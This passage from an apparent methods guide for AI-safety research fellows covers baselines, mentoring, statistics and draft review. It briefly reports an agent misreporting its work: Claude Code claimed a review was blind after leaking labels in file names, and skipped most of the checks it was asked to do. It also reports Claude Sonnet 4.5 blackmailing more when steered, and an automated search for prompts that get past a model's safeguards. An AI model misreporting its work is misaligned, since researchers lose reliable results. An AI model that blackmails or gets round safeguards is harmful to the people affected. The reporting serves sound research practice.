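| Full check at the start of week 11 | 10 | 3 | 30% |

(MATS's Autumn 2026 program is one of those that last ten weeks.)

The 5% threshold assumes that a day on the next project is worth as much as a day on the first, but a pair who have to find a second idea in a hurry may get less from it. If the freed days are worth half as much, the threshold rises to about 9.5%. It also roughly doubles if the check detects only half the cases in which a simple method would have sufficed, for instance because the pair wrote a poor prompt. Finally, the calculation treats a redundant detector as worthless. If the pair would have got half its value anyway, as practice or as a modest paper, the threshold is 10%.

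These corrections matter more in combination. If the redundant detector and the freed days are both worth half, the check is never worthwhile in this calculation, because 57 half-value days are worth less than 60 of them. Those values are plausible for newcomers whose main aim is to learn. But the calculation also assumes that the pair can use the result only to switch projects. In the example, they use it to aim the detector at a specific weakness, which helps even when no simple method suffices.

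The estimate of the extra work is probably too high as well. Anyone who publishes a detector will have to report baselines eventually, so an early check mostly means doing that work sooner. The pair may need to run the methods again on new test answers, but by then they will have the code.

The hardest number to estimate is p, the chance that a simple method will be enough. There seems to be no published count of fellowship projects in which a simple method was enough, and the Google DeepMind team chose its cases because they support its point. Still, fellows who skip the check based on the 5% figure are claiming to be 95% sure in advance that no simple method will work. That is a lot of confidence, especially for a detection project, since Nanda reported that autoencoders did worse than steering vectors and linear probes when his team already knew which concept it wanted to detect or change.

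A simple method that wins on today's model may still not suffice for the project's purpose. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post expected prefilling to stop working as models become more capable and learn to detect it. The commenter suggested testing this now by giving a model knowledge of prefill attacks and seeing whether prefilling still works. A pair with a day to spare could run that test before giving up on a new method.

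### Sprints as an entrance test

Nanda's MATS stream uses short projects to choose its fellows. He asks applicants to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and to send him a write-up. They may spend up to two more hours on a summary. About 32 applicants get through. They spend the first three weeks of the online phase preparing part-time, partly through practice projects of a few days each, and then do a two-week sprint in pairs. The sprint largely decides who gets the eight or so places.

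Applications for the Summer 2026 edition closed on 23 December 2025, according to DMANET, and the online phase ran from 2 February to 6 March. MATS reported that his stream already used this selection method in winter 2023–24, when a month of remote training ended in a research sprint that informed admission decisions.

Mentors can learn from a sprint whether people try the obvious method and what they do if it works, which is hard to tell from a proposal. Nanda says he values clear writing, good taste in problems, technical skill, truth-seeking, scepticism and pragmatism. He doesn't list baselines separately, but an applicant who built something elaborate where a prompt would do would be unlikely to score well on pragmatism. He explicitly tells newcomers that they need to show a steering vector beats changing the system prompt, not just that it gets decent results. He also suggests working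 in sprints of one to two weeks and switching projects after each one unless the current project is going very well.

Competition for eight places could easily push people towards impressive techniques and flattering comparisons. Nanda says he thinks better of a well-analysed negative result than of a poorly supported positive one, but the 32 people competing for his attention may not believe him. Candidates who miss out may still have other opportunities. Arthur Conmy says on his MATS stream page that he interviews some of the candidates Nanda can't take, and in one 2025 cohort Nanda helped eight to ten people who weren't admitted turn their sprint projects into papers.

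In the Summer 2026 edition, the sprint ended 12 weeks before the program began on 1 June, so a baseline from the sprint needs to be rerun, just like one from an early application.

Most MATS applicants don't do a sprint of this length. For Winter 2027, MATS gave applicants to its empirical track one or two standardised assessments of research taste and technical skill, with a coding test of three to five hours. Its description of the assessments doesn't mention baselines, so it is unclear whether the tasks reward applicants for trying one.

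### The case for a slower start

Fellows in Team Shard, a MATS stream led by Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic, spent about five of the 12 weeks in Winter 2026 exploring, two and a half times as long as one of Google DeepMind's two-week periods. The mentors encouraged them to pursue their own ideas.

The contrast is smaller than it looks because the fellows ran small trial experiments, which are similar to baseline checks, and presented their progress to the mentors every week. The five weeks were probably more like a series of short trials than one long one. The fellow who described the period enjoyed it and valued the emphasis on finding a good idea, but we can't tell from one person's account whether this improved the eventual project.

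Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic departs further from the rules. According to Google DeepMind, the team takes an interesting question or a strange behaviour and tries everything on it, including probes, steering and prefilled answers, until it understands it. The team can often then turn the insight into an objective task, but Lindsey is wary of focusing on such tasks any earlier.

His work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows why. It began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and the model blackmailed more. Nobody would have set "more blackmail" as a proxy task. Optimising for it would have been harmful, because the purpose was to learn how often the model misbehaves, and a method tuned to produce misbehaviour can't measure that. Checking that a steering vector suppresses the model's awareness of tests was a more sensible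 task, but it was too loose to guide the work. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests altogether without causing any blackmail, so the researchers had to keep experimenting to understand the difference.

Another example is his MATS project on what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, which began with a month or two of exploration. The fellow and her colleagues eventually found that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to track how assistant-like the model was. They could set a task only after that finding. They held the model at the assistant end and tested whether it became harder to manipulate without losing ability. If they had insisted on a task at the start, the project might have made no progress.

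The two teams disagree more about when to have a task than about simple methods. Lindsey's researchers use many of the tools on the Google DeepMind list, including the simple steering vector that worked on Sonnet 4.5. A fellow who prefers their approach can therefore postpone the task and still begin with simple tools, though the end date is harder to give up.

Google DeepMind replies that Lindsey's team can work with loose rules because it has early access to new models and good judgement. The point about access is convincing, because people who are among the first to look inside a model, and who can also see private training data, are likely to find something worth studying almost anywhere, so stopping early matters less. Most fellows plainly lack that access. The point about judgement is less convincing, because fellows develop judgement partly by exploring, and a mentor can guide them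 in the meantime. The interpretability team itself suggests that people who go through several rounds of exploration without validating anything should switch to projects with a task, where they will build skills that make later exploration more productive.

A broader objection is that the most important discoveries come from undirected work and that short deadlines cut them off. One commenter on the post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the effects of their theories before inventing them. The team concedes that the objection might be right, and its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work to do. It still thinks that too many researchers in the field prefer such work and that researchers more often persist too long than give up too soon, but it offers no data for either belief. Its fallback argument is that the two-week limit only sets a date for a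 deliberate decision, when researchers with fresh ideas can choose to continue.

Projects aimed at understanding need baselines less. They don't have to show that their tools are the best available, but they do have to make a prediction that could fail. In one MATS project, fellows found signals inside a model that seemed to indicate whether the model knew any facts about a named person or thing. If that was right, strengthening or weakening the signals should change whether the model answered a question or said it didn't know, and it did. The team wants such predictions to be about what a model does, because a claim that some internal feature looks meaningful is weaker evidence.

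But Google DeepMind also argues that few safety projects qualify. Insights into a current model seldom help directly with future ones, so unless the phenomenon itself matters for safety, the lasting contribution is usually evidence about which methods work. The team says this applies to its own project on known and unknown names, which it values more as evidence that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovery than for its findings about made-up answers. By the team's own standard, that makes comparison with other tools important again. A fellow who plans to skip baselines because a project is about understanding should first ask whether anyone would care about the finding if it held only for this one model.

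## Asking about baselines in weekly meetings

At the end of week 2, the hypothetical pair have a judge prompt that gets about 85% of the answers right, a known weakness to aim at, and 50 working days left. Until they have a draft, only their mentor and research manager see their work regularly, usually for an hour or two a week. A baseline can easily go out of date in these weeks, because the pair improve their detector every day and have no particular reason to go back to the prompt.

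### How much a mentor can check

Mentors vary widely in how much time they give fellows. The median in winter 2023–24 was two hours a week per fellow, but MATS put the mean at 3.0, so some mentors must have given far more time than most. Nanda meets each pair in his stream for 1.5 hours a week and gives some help on Slack. Turner says he meets each Team Shard fellow for about 45 minutes a week, besides a team lunch and occasional meetings with Alex Cloud. He contrasts this with streams where fellows get a half-hour call with a remote mentor. He is advertising his own stream, but one fellow in winter 2023–24 did describe weekly calls of 20 to 30 minutes towards the end of the program, mostly spent reporting progress.

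Nanda's check-ins total 18 hours over 12 weeks. Two fellows working 40 hours a week put in 960 hours over the same period, so their mentor is present for just under 2% of the work. In 90 minutes, a mentor can study a few charts, read a prompt and perhaps 20 of the answers that a method got wrong, and ask what else the pair have tried, but can't rerun an experiment or read through the code. The mentor therefore depends on what the pair choose to show, which will mostly be the detector if they are excited about it.

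Slack helps a little between meetings. The Winter 2026 fellow in Team Shard found that busy mentors had patches of free time for messages, and advised replying quickly to get feedback midweek. A mentor can ask "What does the prompt get on this?" in a message, and the pair can answer with one number if they have kept the baseline up to date.

### The research manager's questions

Programs can also raise the subject through research managers. Until 2023, MATS offered fellows "Scholar Support", optional sessions on planning, productivity and careers. The staff who ran them did not usually meet mentors, and two fellows with the same mentor might see different staff, so nobody was well placed to notice a problem the fellows shared.

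In the autumn 2023 extension phase, a MATS coordinator in London and one of the mentors, Ethan Perez, tried something closer to project management. The coordinator held a compulsory weekly check-in with each of Perez's fellows, built around four standing questions:

- how the project was going
- what the main bottlenecks were
- whether the fellow's computing needs had changed
- whether the fellow had any feedback for Perez

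The coordinator then condensed the answers into a weekly report for Perez, who said that the notes gave him almost all the value of his one-to-one check-ins and wished they had started sooner. MATS made this its main form of support for the next cohort. Of the 56 fellows who answered the final survey that winter, 92% had met a research manager at least once. The median fellow estimated that the meetings added 10 productive hours, and the median mentor estimated four. People gave these estimates at the end of a program they liked, but the figures suggest that the meetings were at least not a burden. MATS now says that its research managers meet weekly with most fellows and mentors.

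None of the four questions is about baselines. A fellow might mention one under "how is the project going?", but a fellow whose new method is improving will probably just say that it is going well. A fifth question could be:

> Which simple method currently does best on your task, what does it score, and when did you last try to improve it?

In week 5, the pair might answer:

> The judge prompt gets 86% on the practice answers. We last changed it on day 10. The detector is at 89% after 15 days of work.

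The research manager only needs to copy the answer into the report, not to know whether 86% is a good score. The mentor can then see that the pair have spent three weeks on one method and none on the other. If the date is still day 10 two weeks later, the manager can ask why. Fellows who have no task yet can give the date they have set for finding one.

The extra question might change what fellows do, but this is only a guess. They could learn to recite the same answer every week, as people do with most standing questions. Still, asking it would take about a minute, and one set of staff would cover every stream, including those whose mentors never think to ask.

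### A weekly slide review

According to the same Winter 2026 fellow, Team Shard's week revolved around a Thursday morning meeting. The fellow and a teammate had just under an hour to present the past week's experiments from slides, discuss the results with their mentors and plan the following week. The fellow valued the precise feedback but found it "a little soul-crushing" to learn that a full day's work had been doomed from the start. With weekly meetings, though, a flawed experiment usually lasts no more than a week.

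The two fellows largely followed a published guide to research slides, very probably *Tips On Empirical Research Slides*, by James Chua and John Hughes. Chua and Hughes are both former MATS fellows, and Hughes works under Perez. The guide's advice matches the habits the fellow describes, such as keeping one deck for the whole project, with the newest slides at the front and full prompts at the back.

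Much of the guide's advice makes baselines easier to discuss. Chua and Hughes want every chart to show error bars and the prompt behind the measurement, so that people in the meeting can criticise the experiment. Their typical bar chart shows the model before the intervention, a control, and the model afterwards. They also suggest preparing a backup slide called "Proposed baselines", on simple ways the results could be invalid.

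That slide is among the backup slides, which fellows show only if the conversation turns to them, so a mentor who doesn't ask about baselines won't see it. A control also isn't necessarily a baseline in this report's sense. In a study that trains a model on special data, the control might be the same model trained on ordinary data. That comparison helps to show that the special data caused the change, but not whether a prompt would have done the same. The pair could solve both problems by giving the best simple method its own bar in the main chart every week.

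According to the guide, mentors also concentrate on sanity checks and controls when an experiment worked, and on finding out why when it failed. Debugging a failed experiment can therefore take up the whole meeting, when a simple method might already have made the new method unnecessary. The bar for the simple method is most useful in those weeks.

Chua at first needed one to two days to make good slides, and about half a day with practice. One commenter on the guide thought crude slides were fine and warned against spending an hour to save the audience five minutes.

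### When only one method improves

By day 50, the pair have spent eight weeks on their detector and about a day on the prompt. Suppose the detector now gets 88% and the prompt 85%. The detector may score higher because it is a better method, or because they spent more time improving it. Nobody has to be dishonest for the effort to be this uneven, since people naturally work on the thing they are building.

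Google DeepMind built probes to catch people asking Gemini for help with cyberattacks, and its tests of them show how to treat a baseline more fairly. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared several new probe designs with older designs and with prompted models acting as judges. They trained every probe in their main comparison from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data, separate from the test data. For the judges, they tried eight alternatives to a prompt that colleagues had written, saw no significant improvement, and kept the original.

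As a prompted judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest weighted error in the main results, at 2.04%, against 2.50% for the best of the team's own designs. Many of the error bars are wide, and the team describes its best probes as comparable in accuracy to the larger Gemini models. The probes also cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Combining the two methods, by passing the roughly 8% of cases where the probe was unsure to the language model, gave a lower error than either method alone. If the team had used a weak prompt as the baseline, it might have claimed that probes were simply more accurate, and would have missed the more useful finding that the two work best together.

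In another part of the project, the team tested its classifiers with a system in which one model used feedback to rewrite a harmful request repeatedly until it got through. The system was not significantly better than asking Gemini 2.5 Pro once to hide the request in a story, so the team used the single prompt.

The pair can treat both methods equally without spending eight weeks on the prompt. A prompt usually stops improving much sooner than a detector does, and they can stop working on it once several serious changes in a row have made no difference. They should be able to tell their mentor how many versions of each method they have tried, and on which answers.

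They should also rerun the prompt whenever the task changes. If they remove 12 ambiguous answers after studying the detector's mistakes, the detector's score will probably rise. Unless they score the prompt again on the same reduced set, part of the gap between the two scores will come from removing those answers.

### The best of many attempts

Trying many versions creates a further problem, because the highest score in a group is partly the luckiest. Imagine several detectors that are all exactly as good as the prompt, with a true accuracy of 85%. The pair score each one on the same 200 answers and keep the best. If the detectors make unrelated mistakes, the expected score of the winner depends on how many there are:

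| Detectors tried | Expected score of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 20 | 90% |
| 100 | 91% |
| 2,500 | 93% |

Five attempts are enough to produce the pair's three-point gain by chance alone. In practice, successive versions of a detector share many of their mistakes, so the effect is smaller, but it always favours the method with more attempts.

The pair's baseline paragraph already contains the remedy, which is to develop on the practice answers and score once on the test answers. The winner's practice score will still be inflated, but its test score won't be. Kramár and colleagues went further and drew their test data from different sources than their validation data. They also noticed that the starting point that did best on the test data, out of 100, was often much better than the one they had picked by validation. Reporting that one would have overstated how well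 their probes could be expected to work in use.

Weekly meetings can undermine this arrangement. If the mentor asks every week how the detector scores on the test answers, and the pair adjust their method in response, then after ten weeks they have fitted the method to the test set. Mentors should look at practice scores during the project and wait until the end to use the test answers.

Luck in the starting point can affect a detector's score. In the Gemini work, choosing the best starting point instead of a typical one reduced the test error measure by a median of 0.003. Replacing a basic linear probe with the best design reduced it by 0.039, more than 13 times as much. If the pair's detector varies by two points when they retrain it with nothing changed, a three-point lead over the prompt is weak evidence that the detector is better.

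### How many answers the pair need

The final comparison also needs enough answers. For a score p on n answers, the standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from one sample to another, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error for a score of 85% on 200 answers is √(0.85 × 0.15/200), or 2.5 points, so the prompt's 95% interval is about ±5 points. The detector's 88% is well inside that interval.

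It is tempting to conclude that the two methods are indistinguishable, but overlapping intervals are a poor test when both methods have answered the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference question by question. Many answers are easy for both methods or hard for both, and those tell us nothing about which is better. Only the answers on which they disagree matter. For the pair, the counts might be:

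| | Prompt right | Prompt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detector right | 160 | 16 |
| Detector wrong | 10 | 14 |

The methods disagree on 26 answers, or 13%. The detector is right on 16 of these and the prompt on 10. McNemar's test, the standard one for this kind of data, compares those two counts. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in three. The interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +8 points, so the prompt could be slightly better.

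To find out how many answers would settle the matter, the pair can fix two probabilities in advance. They accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, which contributes 1.96 to the formula, and they want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which contributes 0.84. If each method had its own separate set of answers, the number needed per method would be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/δ²

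where δ is the difference in accuracy. With p₁ = 0.85, p₂ = 0.88 and δ = 0.03, n is about 2,030. If both methods classify the same answers and disagree on a share d of them, the number is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²)/δ²

With d = 0.13, n is about 1,125. If the methods disagreed on only 5% of answers, n would be about 430. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 23% and need as many answers as in the first formula. In his own example, Miller finds that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, which is similar to the 1,125 here, and he suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000.

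The pair planned 200 new test answers. If the detector really is three points better, a test of that size has only about a one-in-five chance of showing it. A positive result would also exaggerate the lead. With 26 disagreements, the detector would have to win at least 19 to pass the usual 5% threshold, which is a lead of six points, twice the true one. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) explain in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that underpowered tests generally exaggerate the effects they detect. They estimated that the smallest test set in a popular group of language benchmarks, with 147 items, could reliably detect only improvements of about 5.3 points or more. The improvements claimed on it averaged 1.7 points.

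If 200 answers take a day or two to collect, 1,125 take between one and two weeks, which is a lot of time in a 12-week project. The pair can reduce the number by testing a narrower claim. Suppose the prompt catches half of the true but misleading answers and the detector catches 70%. Detecting a difference of 20 points takes only about 90 misleading answers, even if the methods' mistakes are unrelated. The pair would need honest answers too, since a detector that flagged every answer would catch all the misleading ones. The narrower claim is also more interesting than "three points better overall".

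Repeating the measurement also helps, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) similarly reports that averaging repeated predictions and comparing models on the same questions lets researchers detect differences several times smaller. Neither step removes the uncertainty from having only 198 questions.

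All these figures assume that the answers are independent. If the pair wrote 50 scenarios and collected four answers to each, a method may get all four answers to a scenario right or all four wrong. If that happened for every scenario, the pair would have only 50 answers' worth of information, and the interval would widen from ±5 to ±10 points. On one reading-comprehension test, where several questions share a passage, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error. The problem seems to be widespread. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small, which would turn a reported ±5 points into roughly ±8 to ±12.

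Fellows don't need to calculate paired and clustered intervals by hand. *evalci* (2026) describes a free software library that does this. When its developers re-analysed a public comparison of several models, a third of the gaps between adjacently ranked models were not statistically significant.

The check in week 2 is still valid. The pair wanted to know then whether the prompt left room for improvement, and a score of 170 out of 200 was enough to judge that. The larger numbers matter when they claim to have improved on the prompt.

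### Baselines run by coding agents

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision, have made baselines much easier to run. An agent can write a judge prompt, train a linear probe and score both overnight. It can also try 20 prompts as easily as one, so the pair have little excuse for an untuned baseline.

The agent's work still needs checking. The Winter 2026 fellow, who used Anthropic's Claude Code every day, thought it wrote working code very quickly but was bad at scientific thinking. When asked to have other agents review two datasets blind and guess which behaviour one of them contained, it often put the behaviour's name in the file name, then reported that the review was blind. It also tended to dismiss bad results as noise, and when asked to check 150 responses, it often looked at fewer than a tenth of them. The fellow settled on running two agents at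 once, because with four serious experiments going, every one had a critical logical flaw that the fellow missed.

This is one person's experience with models from early 2026, and the fellow expected it to become outdated quickly. The fellow didn't try other companies' agents on the same work. But the failures are easy to look for, and they can distort baselines. If an agent writes a careless prompt or scores only part of the test set, the baseline looks weak and the detector looks good, so the pair have no reason to investigate. If a file name reveals which answers are lies, the judge will look better than it is, and the pair may abandon a good project.

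Agents also make many more attempts at the new method, which makes the problem of the luckiest score much larger. Kramár and colleagues tested about 2,500 probe designs generated by AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. The error on the validation data fell sharply at the start, but the researchers believe this came from "climbing randomness", because some random starting points suited the measure. On the test data, the winning designs improved on the original probe by less than the validation scores had suggested. The team reduced the problem by averaging over several starting points when scoring each design.

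The team used AlphaEvolve to search for prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and AlphaEvolve sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers. The scoring counted a missing response as a success. The team fixed the scoring and reported that surprises of this kind were common.

The search closed about half the gap between the original probe and the best that the team thought possible. But a probe the researchers had designed themselves did just as well, coming out ahead in 51% of resamples of the results. Anyone who reports gains from an automated search should make the same comparison with a good design made by hand.

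One of the researchers on the probe project later raised the issue in a comment on someone else's automated search for better sparse autoencoders. The researcher suspected that many of the reported gains from automated research are noise, since AI systems can try far more ideas than people can. The person who ran the search largely agreed but still thought it was worthwhile if even a tenth of the results led to a real insight. Both positions are reasonable. An agent's 2,500 attempts are a good source of ideas, as long as the pair test the one they choose on answers the agent never saw.

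### What to ask to see

A mentor can't check everything in a 45-minute meeting, but can make a few quick requests that a researcher would struggle to meet without having done the work.

| Ask to see | What may come to light |
|---|---|
| The best simple method and the new one in one chart, with the date of each run | A baseline nobody has touched since week 2 |
| The number of versions tried for each method | Unequal tuning, or a winner chosen by luck |
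| The full baseline prompt | Missing instructions, such as what counts as a lie |
| The interval for the difference between the methods | A gap too small for the test set |
| The answers on which the methods disagree | Wrong labels, or a kind of answer that one method misses |
| One exact input that the judge received, and a count of its verdicts | Labels left in file names, or answers the agent skipped |

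In most weeks, the chart and the number of versions are enough, and the interval matters mainly when the pair begin to claim an improvement. A mentor with time for only one more check should read the disagreements, since there are just 26 and they take about ten minutes. If the detector's 16 wins are mostly misleading answers, it is doing what the pair built it to do. If the wins are a mixture and the pair mislabelled three of them, the six-answer lead is more or less gone.

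## Critiquing the draft before publication

By week 11, the hypothetical pair have a detector that scores 88%, a judge prompt that scores 85%, and a draft claiming that the detector is better. The people who review the draft have the last chance to find a stronger baseline before outside readers do.

### Who reads a draft

The mentor usually reads the draft first, often as a co-author. Mentors know the project well, so they spot mistakes quickly, but they are poor critics of its premise. The pair's mentor, for example, agreed to the detector on day 10 and has watched its score rise since.

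Someone else on the mentor's team, or a fellow from another stream, is less invested in the draft. The best reader may be someone who worked on the same problem a year earlier and remembers which obvious methods did well. In its account of the Spring 2024 extension, MATS regretted missing such a chance when new fellows were extending a former fellow's research and at first didn't know about that person.

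Lab teams also read each other's work. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) collects short notes that the interpretability team asks readers to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. One note from May lists three authors and a separate editor, which is evidence that a colleague worked on the text but doesn't show whether the editor asked about baselines.

For a larger paper in July 2026, Anthropic invited comments from outside the company. Its researchers argued that language models have something like a working memory, a small set of internal representations that the models can report on and reason with. They also introduced a tool for reading it, the Jacobian lens, which estimates how an activation affects the words the model is likely to produce later. The commenters were two neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness had inspired the work, four researchers who study whether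 AI systems could be conscious, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a competitor. Anthropic published their responses together.

Early readers can change more of a paper, because a reader who comes in a week before publication can rarely get new experiments. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes a contribution from neuroscientists who exchanged several rounds of comments with Jack Lindsey in late May and early June, while Anthropic was still revising the report, partly in response to their questions. In their first draft, they objected that nobody had shown information entering the workspace in an all-or-nothing way, as their theory requires, and asked whether holding one idea in mind interferes with another. Passages they added later describe new analyses of both points. Given ambiguous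 evidence, the model's later layers quickly settled on one reading, and its arithmetic got moderately worse when it had to keep a concept in mind.

### A baseline from an invited reader

Nanda also reran some of the experiments, as he describes in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). Working from an advance draft, he and two MATS fellows, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, rebuilt the lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, a model anyone can download.

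One experiment used questions with an unstated middle step, such as "What is the capital of the country that makes champagne?" If the model gets from champagne to Paris through France, then replacing its internal representation of France with that of another country should change the answer. Anthropic's researchers found that it did. Nanda's group tried a simpler baseline, swapping the representation of the answer itself. On Qwen, this was more effective throughout than swapping the middle step. The Qwen result therefore can't show that the model reasons through France, because its representations of France and Paris may simply be close together.

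Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy, and he still believes the main claim. In Anthropic's own tests on Claude, swapping the middle step worked much better than swapping the answer in the layers that matter, and the company's follow-up experiments counted against his alternative explanation. He also had no good alternative explanation for some other results, such as an intervention that changed how a model led up to a rhyme. But his group failed to reproduce the poetry and arithmetic results on Qwen, which he thinks may be due to the group's own errors or to Qwen being a weaker model. The evidence is therefore better for Claude than for the models that outsiders can check.

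Anthropic chose its readers, and Nanda says he already suspected that such a working memory existed, so the panel was not neutral. Publishing the comments at least lets everyone see the doubts. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a later and less friendly critic reports that an older and simpler tool, the logit lens, ranked the correct answer higher in all 11 layers tested. The critic fitted the newer lens on 30 text sequences and then on 150. The small sample is a weak objection to this result, since Anthropic found that fitting on ten sequences worked almost as well as fitting on a thousand. The choice of GPT-2 matters more, because a small model from 2019 may do little of the multi-step reasoning that the new lens is meant to reveal.

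Nanda's group found that a coding agent could do most of the replication from the paper, although Nanda recommends checking its work. Readers who could once only suggest a check, such as swapping the answer, can now run it themselves.

Anthropic's practice on one prominent paper doesn't show how drafts are reviewed at OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, or research organisations such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR. A fellow whose mentor works at one of them should ask who reads drafts there and what they look for.

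### Method and disclosure

Somebody at Anthropic presumably also had to decide that a competitor's employee could see the draft. This is a question of disclosure, and a disclosure review looks for confidential details about a model, private data, or instructions that would help someone do harm. Nanda and the neuroscientists instead reviewed method and interpretation, checking whether the evidence supported the claims.

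When a mentor says that a paper has "been through review" at the company, fellows can easily confuse disclosure review with scientific review. A draft with no baseline can pass a disclosure review, and the company can hold back a paper for reasons unrelated to its baselines.

The pair may also need clearance from their mentor's lab. If that takes a week, they have to submit the paper by the end of day 55, and any baseline a reader suggests after that will come too late or restart the clearance process. They should ask in week 1 whether the lab needs to clear the paper, how long that takes, and whether they may show a draft to outsiders first.

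### What the critic should ask

A critic with one hour should spend most of it looking for the strongest simple method that the pair haven't tried. One way to find it is to list everything the new method was given and then give the same things to a simple method. The pair trained their detector on 300 labelled practice answers, but their judge prompt contains none of them. The obvious method to try is the same prompt with a few of those answers added as labelled examples.

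The critic should also ask that the method and the baseline be tuned equally, and the same applies to any baseline the critic runs. A critic who tries 40 prompts on the test answers and reports the best result repeats the pair's mistake, this time in favor of the baseline.

Then the critic should ask what the pair would claim if the baseline matched their detector, preferably before anyone has run it. They might say that the detector would still be far cheaper to run, or would still catch lies that a judge can't detect. They can test either claim now. If they say there would be no paper, then the project depends on a three-point lead measured on 200 answers, and they have a strong motive not to look for a better prompt.

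### The token-deletion result

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, had to answer these questions after publication. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), by Marks, Rager and colleagues, introduced SHIFT, a method meant to stop a classifier from relying on the wrong cue. The researchers use sparse autoencoders to find the internal features that most influence the classifier. A person then reads those features and judges which are irrelevant to the task, and the researchers switch those off. They can also retrain the classifier afterwards.

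"Sparse Feature Circuits" tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a set of professional biographies, using a classifier that had to tell nurses from professors. Gender predicted profession perfectly in the training data, so the classifier learned to rely on it, but the two were unrelated in the test data. SHIFT raised accuracy to the level of a classifier trained on unbiased data.

A critic then tried the much simpler method of deleting the pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training the classifier on what was left. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* gives the scores below. The layer is the point in the network where the classifier reads activations.

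| Method | Layer | Accuracy on unbiased test data |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on biased biographies, no correction | 4 | 63% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 4 | 93% |
| Trained on unbiased biographies | 4 | 93% |
| Gendered words deleted | 4 | 86.5% |
| Gendered words deleted | 1 | 93.7% |

The SHIFT paper was already public when the critic found the result in December, evidently December 2024. The critic posted it the following spring, after getting feedback from Marks himself.

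The comparison is less lopsided than the last row suggests. On the layer that Marks and colleagues used, deleting words did worse than SHIFT with retraining. It matched SHIFT only after the critic moved to another layer, and the post gives no score for SHIFT there. But the critic's main argument was that the task was too easy to test anything, and the evidence for that was better. With a different model, a classifier that read only the words' initial representations, before any processing by the network, reached 92.7% once the gendered words were deleted. SHIFT also seems to have worked partly by removing words. Before any retraining, switching off all 55 chosen features gave 88.5%, and switching off only the ten closest to the raw words gave 85.6%.

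Marks accepted the main criticism. He wrote that the simple technique's success showed the task was easier than expected, which made him less confident that SHIFT would work on a harder one. He still thought the underlying argument held, because for some problems nobody can collect data that separates the wanted cue from the unwanted one, and few other methods apply to them.

He also distinguished whether a method works as intended from whether it beats the alternatives, a question he thinks people underrate. SHIFT did work as intended, since switching off the features removed the classifier's dependence on gender. He anticipated the defence that word deletion will fail on harder tasks where there is no reason to expect SHIFT to fail, but called the claim about SHIFT shaky. SHIFT might have succeeded only because it amounted to deleting words, in which case it would fail wherever deletion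 fails. Only further tests could settle that. He noted that later studies of similar methods on more complex data had found promising results, though still in fairly artificial settings.

Marks also argues that a strong baseline both weakens the evidence for a particular tool and suggests that fewer tasks need that kind of tool than people thought. How much weight each conclusion deserves depends on the baseline. If another interpretability method does as well as an autoencoder, the result does little to weaken the case for interpretability, but if plain word deletion does as well, researchers should reconsider whether they need to look inside the model for this task at all.

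### When the prompt catches up

The pair send their draft to one of the mentor's colleagues on day 52. She notices that the prompt has no worked examples and adds eight from the practice answers, four of them true but misleading. She uses the practice answers to settle the wording, then scores the new prompt once on the 200 final test answers. On day 54 she reports that the prompt got 176 right, or 88%, the same as the detector.

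The tie is no more precise than the lead was. Suppose the two methods still disagree on 26 answers and each is right on 13 of them. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is then about −5 to +5 points. If d is again the share of disagreements, the number of answers needed to narrow the interval to ±w is

n = 1.96² × d/w²

With d = 0.13 and w = 0.02, n is about 1,250. The pair can write that they found no difference and that a gap of more than about five points is unlikely, but not that the methods are equally good.

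The pair has six working days left, and reporting the tie takes one or two of them. The scores stay the same, but the title changes from a claim about a detector to something like "A judge prompt with eight examples matches a trained lie detector". The result is useful to anyone about to train their own detector, and the pair can publish the prompt and test answers with the paper.

A method that only matches its baseline may not justify a full paper, but the result can still be published in a shorter form. Google DeepMind's 2024 *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* collected short pieces on sparse autoencoders that "didn't meet our bar for a full paper", and these still included baselines. In one piece, the researchers tried to make a small model, GPT-2 XL, write more angrily. A single autoencoder feature did this better than the steering vector from earlier work, for the same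 damage to the model's general ability. The piece also reported mixed results on a second vector, which steered the model towards weddings, where features chosen by hand did notably worse than the original vector. A critic could still have asked how a plain prompt compared, since the piece compares steering vectors only with each other, though GPT-2 XL was not trained to follow instructions.

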